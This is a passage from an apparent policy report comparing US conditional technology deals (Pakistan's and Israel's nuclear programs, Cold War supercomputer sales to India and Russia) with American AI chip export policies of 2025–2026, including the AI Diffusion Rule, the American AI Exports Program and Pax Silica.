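Under the compliance condition, the chance of detecting Pakistan's breach was high and the chance of punishing it was close to zero. American officials had strategic reasons not to punish it. In 1985 the CIA predicted that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance, speed up the nuclear program, and might lose power. Officials who reviewed the policy in 1984 thought they had to choose between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work and ending the partnership, and that Pakistan might get the bomb either way. Pakistan's reverse leverage was particularly strong because the United States was fighting a war through Pakistani territory.

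The laws also made enforcement less likely by allowing only one, very large penalty. Representative Jim Leach said the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable," and he suggested smaller sanctions, such as cutting part of the aid. In December 1987, the arms control agency similarly proposed withholding certain weapons, such as AWACS radar planes, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment. An official who read the proposal wrote "NO" beside it. The administration therefore never found out whether it could have used the planes to get Zia to give up some enrichment without causing a break that endangered the Afghan supply line.

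Israel shows that a patron can excuse a breach even when it doesn't need its client this badly, either because punishing the breach would be unpopular at home or because the patron has decided that the promise mattered less than it had said. The United States was not fighting a war through Israel in 1969. Nixon's reasoning is poorly documented, but the evidence points to domestic politics and a belief that a secret bomb would do limited harm. Kissinger wrote in a draft memo that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

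### Was partial restraint worth having?

Some scholars think this account is too harsh on American policy. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) found in *Keeping the bombs in the basement* that Washington tried to stop the nuclear programs of Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. When that failed, it made deals to prevent nuclear tests, public declarations, the assembly of weapons or the transfer of nuclear material to other countries. On this view, the understanding with Meir was a fallback that saved part of the original aim.

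The case for continuing support has some merit. Israel still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and Pakistan did not test one until 1998. Kissinger feared in 1969 that an open Israeli arsenal might lead the Soviet Union to supply nuclear weapons to Arab states. Aid to Pakistan also kept the Afghan insurgents supplied until the Soviet army left, and Reagan's officials valued that more than enforcing the 5% enrichment limit.

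It is harder to show that the deals caused the restraint, because much of it required the clients to give up little. Eshkol had told the American ambassador in 1963 that he preferred to leave Nasser unsure whether Israel was working toward a bomb, and a test would have ended the uncertainty. American experts thought in 1985 that Pakistan could be highly confident in its weapon without testing it. Promises not to test therefore look somewhat like the speed limit of 200 kilometers an hour that Downs and his colleagues used as an example. The restraint on transfers failed in Pakistan's case. A. Q. Khan, who had helped found the country's buying network, went on to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

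The 1990 aid cut-off provides a rough comparison. Some time afterward, the American official Reginald Bartholomew went to Islamabad with three conditions for resuming aid. The Pakistanis told him they had stopped producing highly enriched uranium and had met a second condition about the form in which they kept it, according to a summary of a British government file, Nonproarchive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023). The third condition was to destroy the cores, which they said domestic politics made impossible. If they were telling the truth about production, losing the aid had achieved a halt that Reagan's letters and missiles had not, though stopping was easier for a country that already had material for weapons.

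## Supercomputers and export controls in the Cold War

The closest precedent for selling AI chips on conditions is the sale of an American supercomputer to India. The two countries bargained over it for almost two years, while the United States was waiving its nuclear conditions for Pakistan. India wanted the computer to forecast the monsoon, but American officials feared that Indian engineers would use it to design weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. They eventually sold India a weaker model, with rules about who could use it and a guard to enforce them.

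### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep Western technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes it as an exclusive, informal organization that worked largely out of public view. Its members kept common lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto another's sale. Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998) points out that this veto gave CoCom more force than its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has none.

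Supercomputers became an export control problem in the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research began selling them. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, identifies three premises behind the controls. The first was that some important military problems, such as designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and tracking submarines, required very fast computers. The second was that hostile countries had scientists who could use such machines. The third was that the machines had features that made it possible to control them.

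The third premise held until the mid-to-late 1980s because supercomputers were few, large, and dependent on the vendor's support for years. A thief would have had to move one and then maintain it without the vendor's staff, the only people who knew how. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a supercomputer during the Cold War.

The controls also depended on having few sellers. When Japanese companies began to build competitive supercomputers in the early 1980s, the United States negotiated a 1984 agreement with Japan to regulate exports jointly. It covered a list of the ten or so fastest machines. The two governments didn't publish the terms, and American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced them less strictly. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second,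 and gave each other 30 days to review license applications, which let each see whether the other was about to undercut it.

### A weaker Cray for the monsoon

In November 1984 India and the United States concluded a memorandum of understanding on technology transfer. A minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that it covered every item on the American lists of controlled civilian and military goods. The Observer Research Foundation dates the signing to December and says India first gave an assurance that the technology would not go to nuclear uses. Officials settled the procedures in May 1985. By December 1985 the United States had agreed to export a General Electric engine for India's planned Light Combat Aircraft, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of super computers for Navy and I.A.F. by U.S.A* (1985).

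The supercomputer took longer, with negotiators reaching a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986 after a year of deadlock. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported that the details were secret, but that Washington had apparently dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections. India had rejected both demands as violations of its sovereignty.

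India also showed interest in a Japanese machine. Washington and Tokyo had agreed that November on ground rules for competing over the sale, and American officials were already complaining that the Japanese weren't following them. India therefore had some bargaining power, though less than if the two suppliers had competed freely, and used it to hold out for a recent model. N. Seshagiri, the head of the government's computer development, said India would not pull old technology out of the "garbage pit."

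India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington, it settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, priced at about $20 million. Until then, Cray had sold that model only to America's Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

The Indian government played down the difference between the two models. In Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987), a minister acknowledged that Washington considered the larger model not "releasable," but said the smaller one had identical processors and met India's needs. The two governments would also consult regularly so that later exports kept pace with technology and with India's growing abilities. This gave India a reason to follow the rules, since doing so might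 earn it a better machine, though Washington had not promised one.

### Did India keep its promise?

Cray's machine went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. A former deputy director at India's space agency, writing in Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, recalls that a gatekeeper appointed by the United States monitored who came in and what they ran. His agency needed more computing power to process radar images but ruled out the Cray because of this monitoring. Even if Washington had given up operating the machine itself, it had evidently kept considerable control over its use.

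The best evidence of compliance comes from Indians who resented the rules. In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that the weather service had turned away engineers who needed the Cray for "urgent calculations" on surface-to-surface missiles and the Light Combat Aircraft, whose engine Washington had approved. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) describes how Cray officials used the article to argue that safeguards worked.

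The engineers had no reason to flatter Cray, so their complaint is fairly good evidence that the guard was effective. It is less reassuring about India's intentions, because it shows that parts of the Indian government wanted to use the machine for exactly what the agreement forbade. It also doesn't rule out that an authorized forecaster secretly ran a calculation for someone else, though the guard was supposed to watch for that too. Still, the arrangement was far better than the visits to Dimona, because the client could not choose the day of monitoring or prepare the rooms for it.

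The American guard left in the same year that the United States and Japan raised their threshold from 195 to 1,500 Mtops. The X-MP/14 was almost certainly below the new limit, so the supervision probably ended because the computer was no longer advanced enough to require it.

### The second Cray and India's own machines

Cray built a second machine for India in 1990, a $10 million model for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in the Bush administration argued for two years about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles. They had more reason to worry about this machine than the one at the weather center in New Delhi, because a research institute runs many kinds of programs and a weather center mostly runs one. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) also calls the institute a key site for missile research.

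India gave up waiting for the computer in December 1992. By March 1993, Cray had found no other buyer and was using it to test replacement parts for other customers. As far as anyone has shown, India had followed the rules in New Delhi, but it still could not get the next machine. In the repeated game, India is the client whose good behavior doesn't protect its access.

India was already developing its own supercomputer. The government had set aside $10 million, and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) built the machine, called PARAM, in three years. It linked as many as 256 small computers that worked on parts of a problem at the same time. Its processors were British "transputers," which the American embargo did not cover. By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore and cost $350,000, according to Auerbach. Its 14 buyers included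 universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. India could also use it for nuclear work without anyone's permission.

PARAM was less capable than its theoretical speed suggested, however. Users had to adapt their own programs so that many processors could share the work. PARAM worked well on the space agency's radar images, cutting the processing time for one scene from eight hours to 40 minutes. The weather program was harder, and a former C-DAC engineer who had helped move it from the Cray said that PARAM's results were inexact and its performance unstable. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that PARAM had met the benchmarks even with a program written for a Cray. The engineer was by then working for the company that sold Crays, so neither man was neutral. But in 1996 the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computer,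 was planning to buy a Cray for its fastest jobs, and the weather center reportedly wanted a newer Cray.

Both sides of the American debate cited the Indian case in their favor. Cray's trade director said that the government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran an organization that campaigned against such exports, thought the policy was vindicated because India had been forced to build its own supercomputer. Johnston reports that opponents of the sale also argued that the delay had slowed India's secret nuclear work and cost American companies little, because India could not have bought an equivalent machine elsewhere. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and nobody has shown how much sooner it would have been ready with a second Cray.

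Cray's version is too simple. C-DAC began selling PARAM machines in 1991, so the three years of work must have begun around 1988, before the Bangalore dispute. The refusal of the X-MP/24 and the slow bargaining over its replacement are more likely causes. American rules also barred Crays from space and nuclear research, and several of the affected laboratories built their own parallel computers. The weather center, which had a Cray, tolerated the conditions and remained a potential customer. This suggests that outright refusal did more than supervision to push India toward domestic production, although their effects are hard to separate because Indian officials resented both.

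Intrusive checks could have the same effect on a smaller scale. The former space agency official recalls that an American team came to inspect two workstations because the orders for them looked alike. His agency then scrapped its workstations and bought ordinary servers that needed no such permission.

Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy institute, concludes from cases in nuclear, space, defense and computing technology that denial works only when several countries jointly control the supply chain, the target cannot easily build its own capabilities, and the target has no other partners. The first condition was not met for PARAM, which used a British chip even though Britain belonged to CoCom. The United States then relaxed its policy, and in 1996 another American company, Digital Equipment, shipped a supercomputer to the same Bangalore institute that had waited for a Cray and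 never received one.

### Supercomputer safeguard plans

The New Delhi rules were an early case of what became standard procedure. By 1992 the American regulations sorted countries into five groups. The United States and Japan applied no controls to each other. Close allies such as Britain had minimal requirements, while buyers in South Korea or Sweden needed a safeguard plan. In the fourth group, the buyer's government also had to certify the plan. The United States normally refused sales to Iran and other restricted countries, and any sale it did approve was subject to every safeguard.

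Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard text from the 2000s, which the computer's user had to sign. It included these promises:

- The user would run only approved work on the computer, and would not move, resell or upgrade it without American permission.
- Security staff would monitor the computer around the clock, approve every user, control passwords, and remove any program that broke the license conditions.
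- The system would record who used it and how, and the user would keep these logs for at least two years.
- Nobody could create, load or run a program from another site without American approval.
- American officials could inspect the site at short notice, read the logs and examine the programs.

Most of these promises were specific enough to check. A missing log was a violation even if inspectors couldn't prove that anyone had used the computer to design weapons. But the plan depended heavily on the user's own staff, who might not report their employer. Most commercial buyers only had to certify that they would use the computer properly.

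The plans also covered fewer machines as computers improved. In 1996 the Clinton administration abolished the legal category of "supercomputer," sorted countries into four new tiers and let the government choose whether to require safeguards (Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, 1996). Officials expected machines of up to 7,000 Mtops to be widely available within two years and saw little point in controlling machines that anyone could buy.

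American officials also made exceptions for friends. In October 1995, experts from five federal agencies voted against selling a Cray supercomputer to Israel's defense ministry because the machine was going to a secret site. Officials later approved the sale, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. The buyer was Israeli intelligence, which wanted the machine to make and break codes, and the US Department of Defense provided the money.

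The requirement for a signed plan has outlasted the machines it was written for. The August 2026 version of *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the Export Administration Regulations still requires one for high-performance computers going to the third tier of countries, alongside newer instructions for AI chips.

### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In January 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several American high-performance computers for its nuclear weapons program. The U.S. government had refused to license such sales. Russia said it needed the computers to keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without test explosions, but American critics feared it would use them to design new weapons.

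In September 1996, Silicon Graphics sent four computers worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main weapons laboratories. The company had not applied for a license, and its chief executive said Russian officials had described the purpose as environmental science. The laboratory's website mentioned nuclear explosives. A guide for American exporters, published by the Commerce Department in 1995, listed the site's "product line" as the development of nuclear weapons, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

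IBM's Moscow subsidiary had a weaker excuse, because it had been negotiating with the other laboratory, Arzamas-16, since early 1995 and had applied for a license in February 1996. In September, still without an answer, it sold 16 computers of a different model through two Russian companies. The Commerce Department rejected the application in October, and the subsidiary sold one more computer in November. The 17 machines sold for $2.1 million, according to Arms Control Association (1998). The subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, but one of its former employees installed at least 16 of them at the weapons laboratory, according to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

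A judge fined IBM's subsidiary $8.5 million, about four times the value of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) records that the Commerce Department added $171,000 and a suspended two-year export ban. The laboratories suffered much less, as Russia refused to return the 16 computers and claimed not to know where the seventeenth was, even after Vice President Al Gore raised the matter.

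Pakistan had broken a promise about enrichment, whereas the laboratories never signed a safeguard plan because they bought the computers without licenses. The system relied on the seller to find out who the customer was, but the seller earned money by not looking too closely. Under the 1996 rules, an exporter could ship a computer of up to 7,000 Mtops to Russia without a license if it judged the buyer to be civilian. Milhollin told Congress that Americans might never have learned of the sales if Mikhailov hadn't boasted about them.

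Similar gaps appeared in China. Buyers there ordered machines of about 1,900 Mtops, just below the 2,000 limit for military users, and then added circuit boards to make them faster. A report by a Senate subcommittee's Republican majority found that American officials had not checked any of the supercomputers exported to China, before or after shipment.

Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to give five agencies ten days to object to any sale of a computer above 2,000 Mtops to Russia, China or other third-tier countries. It also required the Commerce Department to verify the computer's use after delivery. Within two months, the department had drafted rules that would let foreign buyers fill in the verification reports themselves.

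### Neutral countries and section 5(k)

Sweden, Switzerland and Austria were not members of CoCom, so a company there could buy an American computer legally and resell it to the Soviet bloc. Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, as amended in the 1980s, American officials were to negotiate with such countries. If a country agreed to restrictions comparable in practice to CoCom's, its companies would get the same easier licensing as companies in member states.

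The partners had to change their rules in return. Austria amended its foreign trade law in 1984 to control the re-export of foreign technology, and Sweden issued a similar ordinance two years later. Switzerland had limited its strategic exports to the Soviet bloc since an informal understanding with Washington in 1951. Singapore relied mainly on certificates in which its government vouched for the destination of imported goods, and did not pass a general law on strategic exports until 2002.

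These arrangements wrote the promise into the client's own law, so Austrian or Swedish customs officers could stop a shipment that no American had noticed. The law also stayed in force after an individual license expired. In return, the Act directed the president to certify countries whose export controls met certain standards, so that most American goods could be exported to them freely. But the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reported that no president had yet certified any country, not even a member of CoCom.

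CoCom dissolved in 1994, but the privileges largely remained. Under the 1996 rules, companies could re-export American computers of any power to and among the former members and cooperating countries without new permission, though Hong Kong and South Korea were limited to 10,000 Mtops. Singapore, in the second tier, also needed individual licenses above that level, while Sweden and Switzerland, in the first tier, did not.

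The partners' controls lasted too. Austria and Sweden joined the European Union in 1995 and adopted its common export controls, Switzerland passed a new law in 1996, and all three joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. American licensing privileges can't fully explain this, since EU membership gave Austria and Sweden a separate reason to keep controls. The neutral countries also had much less to lose than India. They were wealthy democracies that traded mostly with the West, and nobody asked them to give up a weapons program or let a foreign guard into a government building.

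### From one Cray to thousands of chips

| | The Cray in New Delhi | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One machine | Often thousands in one data center |
| Moving it | A major operation | A single chip is easy to carry |
| Main suppliers | American and Japanese companies | Mostly American designers using a Taiwanese foundry |
| Typical work | Weather forecasts | Many customers' programs, which change constantly |
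| Access | Through a guarded building | Mostly over a network |

Goodman and colleagues judged how controllable a computer was partly by its size, the number sold, the number of distribution channels and how easily buyers could combine small machines into a large one. AI chips are hard to control by all of these measures. The main factor that makes control easier is the small number of suppliers, which puts Washington in a stronger position than in 1987, when India could at least consider buying from a Japanese seller. A large AI data center is also hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. A guard could watch the building, much as one watched the weather center, and location checks on the chips might show whether any had left it.

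Goodman and colleagues also worked out when controls on computers stop making sense. A useful threshold has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound was the performance that buyers could get despite the controls, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected to exceed 16,000 before 2000. The upper bound was the performance that important military work required, starting at about 7,000 Mtops. Because the lower bound was rising so quickly, they thought ordinary computers could handle most military applications by the end of the decade.

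For AI, the upper bound also moves. Each new generation of frontier models needs more compute, so controls on frontier training may stay useful for longer than controls on supercomputers did. But once developers have learned to build a model with a dangerous ability, the compute needed to match that ability tends to fall, and controls aimed at it will weaken as the supercomputer controls did.

Remote access is the biggest difference between Cold War supercomputer controls and today's controls on compute. The standard safeguard plan banned remote access unless American officials gave permission, but such access was already causing problems in the 1990s. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, one Cray was destined for a network that linked Israel's leading universities, including the Technion, for which Washington had refused to license a supercomputer in 1989.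 The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through cloud services a "path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import chips.

A commercial AI data center could not adopt the old ban on remote access, since nearly all its customers are off-site. It can still approve users and keep logs, but checking what they run is much harder. The gatekeeper in New Delhi needed only to tell a weather forecast from a missile calculation, but a training run for a harmless model can look almost exactly like one for a dangerous model, and customers will not readily let an American inspector read their code and data.

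## American terms offered to all partners, 2025–2026

The United States and India negotiated for almost two years over one Cray supercomputer. American officials could hardly negotiate that way with every foreign data center operator that wants AI chips, and between January 2025 and November 2026 they tried four times to set terms for many countries at once.

| Attempt | What Washington asked of a partner | What it offered | Status in late 2026 | Type |
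|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | A formal agreement, and secure data centers | A higher limit on chips | Never enforced | Conditionality |
| Draft rule, early 2026 | Government assurances, inspections, investment in the United States | Licenses for larger purchases | Withdrawn | Conditionality |
| American AI Exports Program, from July 2025 | Nothing beyond ordinary license terms | Help in buying American AI systems | Running | Inducement |
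| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | General cooperation on supply chains | A place in a coalition, possibly funding | Running | Inducement |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said the rule aimed to build "secure ecosystems" for spreading AI abroad. Alper and Nellis later reported for Reuters that officials also wanted to keep much AI data center construction in the United States and send most foreign purchases through a few American cloud companies.

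The rule put every country in one of three tiers. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the main limits, counted in H100s:

- The top tier held the United States and 18 close allies, such as Japan, Canada, Britain and Taiwan. They faced few restrictions.
- Most other countries were in the middle tier. Each could import 50,000 chips, or 100,000 if its government reached a formal agreement with the United States.
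- Countries in the bottom tier, such as China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all.

Two kinds of purchase in the middle tier did not count toward the national cap. An organization could import up to 1,700 chips without a license, and a data center operator that met strict security requirements could become a "National Validated End User" and receive up to 320,000. Validated status was an update to an existing authorization for data centers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

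Suppose a university in a middle-tier country wants 1,500 chips, a cloud company wants 45,000 and a telephone company wants 35,000. The university's order doesn't count toward the country's cap. If the cloud company buys first, 5,000 chips are left under the cap, and the telephone company has to give up most of its project. If the government signs an agreement, the two companies can buy all the chips they want, which is 30,000 more than they could buy without it, and the country still has 20,000 left under its cap.

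The agreement would have been worth much less to other countries. A country that wanted 30,000 chips in total could have had them without promising anything. One that wanted 250,000 for a single large training cluster would still have been 150,000 short after signing, and could only have closed the gap by getting an operator validated. So the agreement mattered most to countries with medium-sized plans, while for the most ambitious ones the main bargain was between American officials and a company. That was probably a good thing, because an operator can guard a building and control access to the model weights, and inspectors can check whether it has done so.

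The caps would also have tightened over time. Epoch AI estimates that 50,000 H100s were about 0.33% of the world's stock in January 2026 and 0.25% in May. A government that saw no reason to sign in the first year might have seen one later. But as usual with such agreements, Washington could not take back the extra 30,000 chips after delivery if the country in the example broke the agreement.

The rule was a fairly pure case of conditional access, because a government could read in advance what it would get for signing and what an operator would get for better security. The rule did not require anyone to invest in the United States. It controlled the weights of some of the most advanced closed models and made cloud companies partly responsible for what customers did with the models they trained. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global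 AI Diffusion* (2025) advised these companies to ask whether a customer planned to export its model, and to apply for a license if the export required one.

### Why the Trump administration dropped it

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have burdened companies and stifled American innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status."

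American technology companies had made the first complaint before the rule came out, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The evidence for the second complaint is weaker because it comes from an administration criticizing its predecessor. The complaint is still plausible, because India, Israel and Singapore were all in the middle tier and none of them considers itself a second-rate partner of the United States.

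The two objections called for different remedies. Officials could have reduced the burden on companies by raising the caps or simplifying the paperwork, but any list that ranks some friends above others will offend those ranked lower. The administration made neither change and promised a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) noted that the administration gave no date for the replacement and did not describe its contents.

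The department kept controls in place and that day also issued guidance to companies on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on letting Chinese developers train models with American chips, and on spotting diversion. The guidance offered foreign governments nothing in exchange for better behavior.

Some of the security requirements for validated operators would not have taken effect until January 2026. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether foreign operators would have met them or whether any government would have signed for the extra 50,000 chips.

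### The draft of early 2026

The promised replacement took more than nine months to reach other agencies for comment. On February 26, 2026, a government website listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" as under review. A week later, reporters described a draft that would have required American permission for almost every export of AI chips, including exports to the 18 allies that the Biden administration had mostly exempted.

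According to Tom's Hardware, larger orders would face stricter terms. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a quick review. Above that, the buyer would need authorization from the Commerce Department before anyone could apply for a license, and would have to disclose its business activities and possibly accept inspections. An operator that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have to commit to investing in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give Washington security assurances. These thresholds can't be compared directly with the old caps because the GB300 is a newer and faster Nvidia chip than the H100.

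Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing the draft, give a somewhat different account. In theirs, government assurances start much lower, for companies that want up to 100,000 chips. Installations of up to 200,000 could also involve visits from American export control officials. Above 200,000, the document mentioned investment *or* security guarantees, so a country might have been able to choose. The difference matters for security because a rich country with that choice might invest instead of giving security guarantees.

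The document also set an unusual condition for small buyers. They could buy fewer than 1,000 chips without a license only if they accepted monitoring by the exporter and ran software that kept the chips from being linked into a larger cluster. If the software worked, a smuggler who collected chips from fifty small buyers could not easily combine them into one training system, so American officials could rely on the software instead of having to trust each buyer.

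The draft also made access conditional, but its terms were more mixed than the Diffusion Rule's. It combined safety terms (inspections and assurances) with investment, which is not a safety term. Alper and Nellis point out that the draft also left out model weights.

Tom's Hardware argues that an investment requirement could double the price of the chips if Washington copied its license terms for the United Arab Emirates, which required a dollar of investment in the United States for every dollar spent at home. That overstates the cost, because an investor owns an asset and may profit from it. But a country with little capital to spare could not meet such a requirement, however carefully it guarded its chips.

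The Commerce Department confirmed that officials were discussing new rules and said they would not resemble the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." On March 13 it withdrew the draft, 15 days after the listing appeared. The official notice gave no explanation, according to *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026). A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with national security. An American official said only that the text had always been a draft.

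### The American AI Exports Program

By then the administration was already working on a program to sell more AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning complete packages from chips to finished applications. The department asked the public for advice that October (Federal Register, 2025) and invited proposals from April to June 2026. It received 78 proposals, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the department named the first 33 consortia and changed "AI" in the program's name to "SI", for super intelligence.

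Each package must cover five layers: hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. American diplomats offer the packages to foreign buyers from what officials call a menu. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 companies leading the 33 consortia, including Microsoft and IBM. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), Salesforce's package consists largely of AI agents running on its own cloud, which uses infrastructure in the United States. A foreign ministry that buys such a service receives no chips, so it has none to divert and can lose access quickly.

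The program offers support but does not guarantee a license, a loan or a customer. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists introductions to foreign governments, priority in the review of export licenses and priority referrals to federal lenders. Applicants could also request other help, such as loan guarantees or political risk insurance.

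The security conditions fall on the sellers:

- Members, subcontractors and local partners may not be based in a "country of concern," a legal category defined in the 2026 defense act, and investors from such a country may not own or control them. Consortia must disclose any hardware that comes from such a supplier.
- Each consortium must describe how it will protect the software and AI systems it supplies. Officials consider whether its plan fits American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones.
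- It must also describe its export control compliance and point out customers or uses that could raise a problem, though it need not know yet who the customers will be.

Duties on American companies are easier to enforce in court than duties on a foreign ministry, but these companies have the same reason not to look closely at their customers as the sellers that supplied the Russian weapons laboratories. The call for proposals places no duties on the buyer's government, which does not have to promise to keep other customers off the system or let anyone evaluate a model. If the sale needs an export license, officials can add such terms then, as they could without the program.

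For the buyer, the program is an inducement, and it could reward a partner for wavering. Proposals have a stronger case when American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, so a government that openly considers Huawei gives Washington a reason to offer it more. This makes sense as a sales strategy, but it resembles the pattern Sullivan and her colleagues found in military aid, which often increased after a client became less cooperative.

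In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models in a package for its own country, as a "National Champion Enterprise." A government could therefore get help running a domestic company's model on American chips, which makes the offer more attractive to countries that worry about dependence.

Before officials had chosen any packages, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would make anyway. The first list gives their worry some support but doesn't settle the matter. It includes Microsoft and IBM, which foreign governments already knew well.

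A second phase, which opened on November 30, may make it easier to attach conditions. Companies can now form a group around a single deal and supply only the layers it needs. Officials will therefore know who the buyer is when they decide whether to help, and could ask the buyer's government for something specific in return.

### Pax Silica

On December 12, 2025, the United States and six partners (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain) signed a declaration on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. They called the initiative Pax Silica. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the next to join, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and the European Commission signed for the European Union in June. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

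Another 2026 document, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by August. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This is a political commitment, not a safety one, and a signatory that wanted to make developers test their models before release would at least have to explain why this was not the kind of regulation it had opposed.

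The promises became a little more concrete on November 15, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's account. The signatories agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and data networks, and sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge whose theft could give a hostile country a military advantage. They also called for stronger enforcement of their own national policies and proposed five working groups, one of them on security and resilience.

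A government could read the passage on theft as covering model weights. But the passage sets no standard or deadline for protecting them, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken its commitment. Pakistan's promise to stay below 5% enrichment was far easier to check. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) finds that the text leaves implementation open, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. In practice, the declaration binds its signatories only to the extent that they want to stay on good terms with one another.

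Chip access does not appear to depend on membership either. The signatories spoke of mutually beneficial access to new technologies, but the State Department's account mentions no quantity of chips and no easier licenses for members. Singapore signed both declarations, yet four days after the San Francisco meeting it came under the new license requirement for advanced chips that Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

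During the Cold War, partners earned easier American licensing under section 5(k) by changing their own laws. Pax Silica asks members to enforce their national policies better but offers no particular benefit for doing so.

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a cargo verification system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be small compared with the cost of large data centers.

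Pax Silica is therefore also a loose form of inducement. It may be good at repairing relations. Five of the ten San Francisco signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been outside the Diffusion Rule's top tier, but they signed as equals with Japan and Britain. Countries left out may view it less favorably. China's Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicizing the AI supply chain.

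### General rules or separate deals?

Biden's officials thought published rules could spread AI abroad while keeping it secure. Such rules help a buyer plan a data center by telling it how many chips it may have and what it must do to get more. If every country faces the same terms, a government also has less to gain by offering Washington an air base or a large investment in exchange for weaker safeguards. Governments could still use influence to win exceptions, as some IMF borrowers did to get lighter punishment, but a published schedule would make those exceptions visible.

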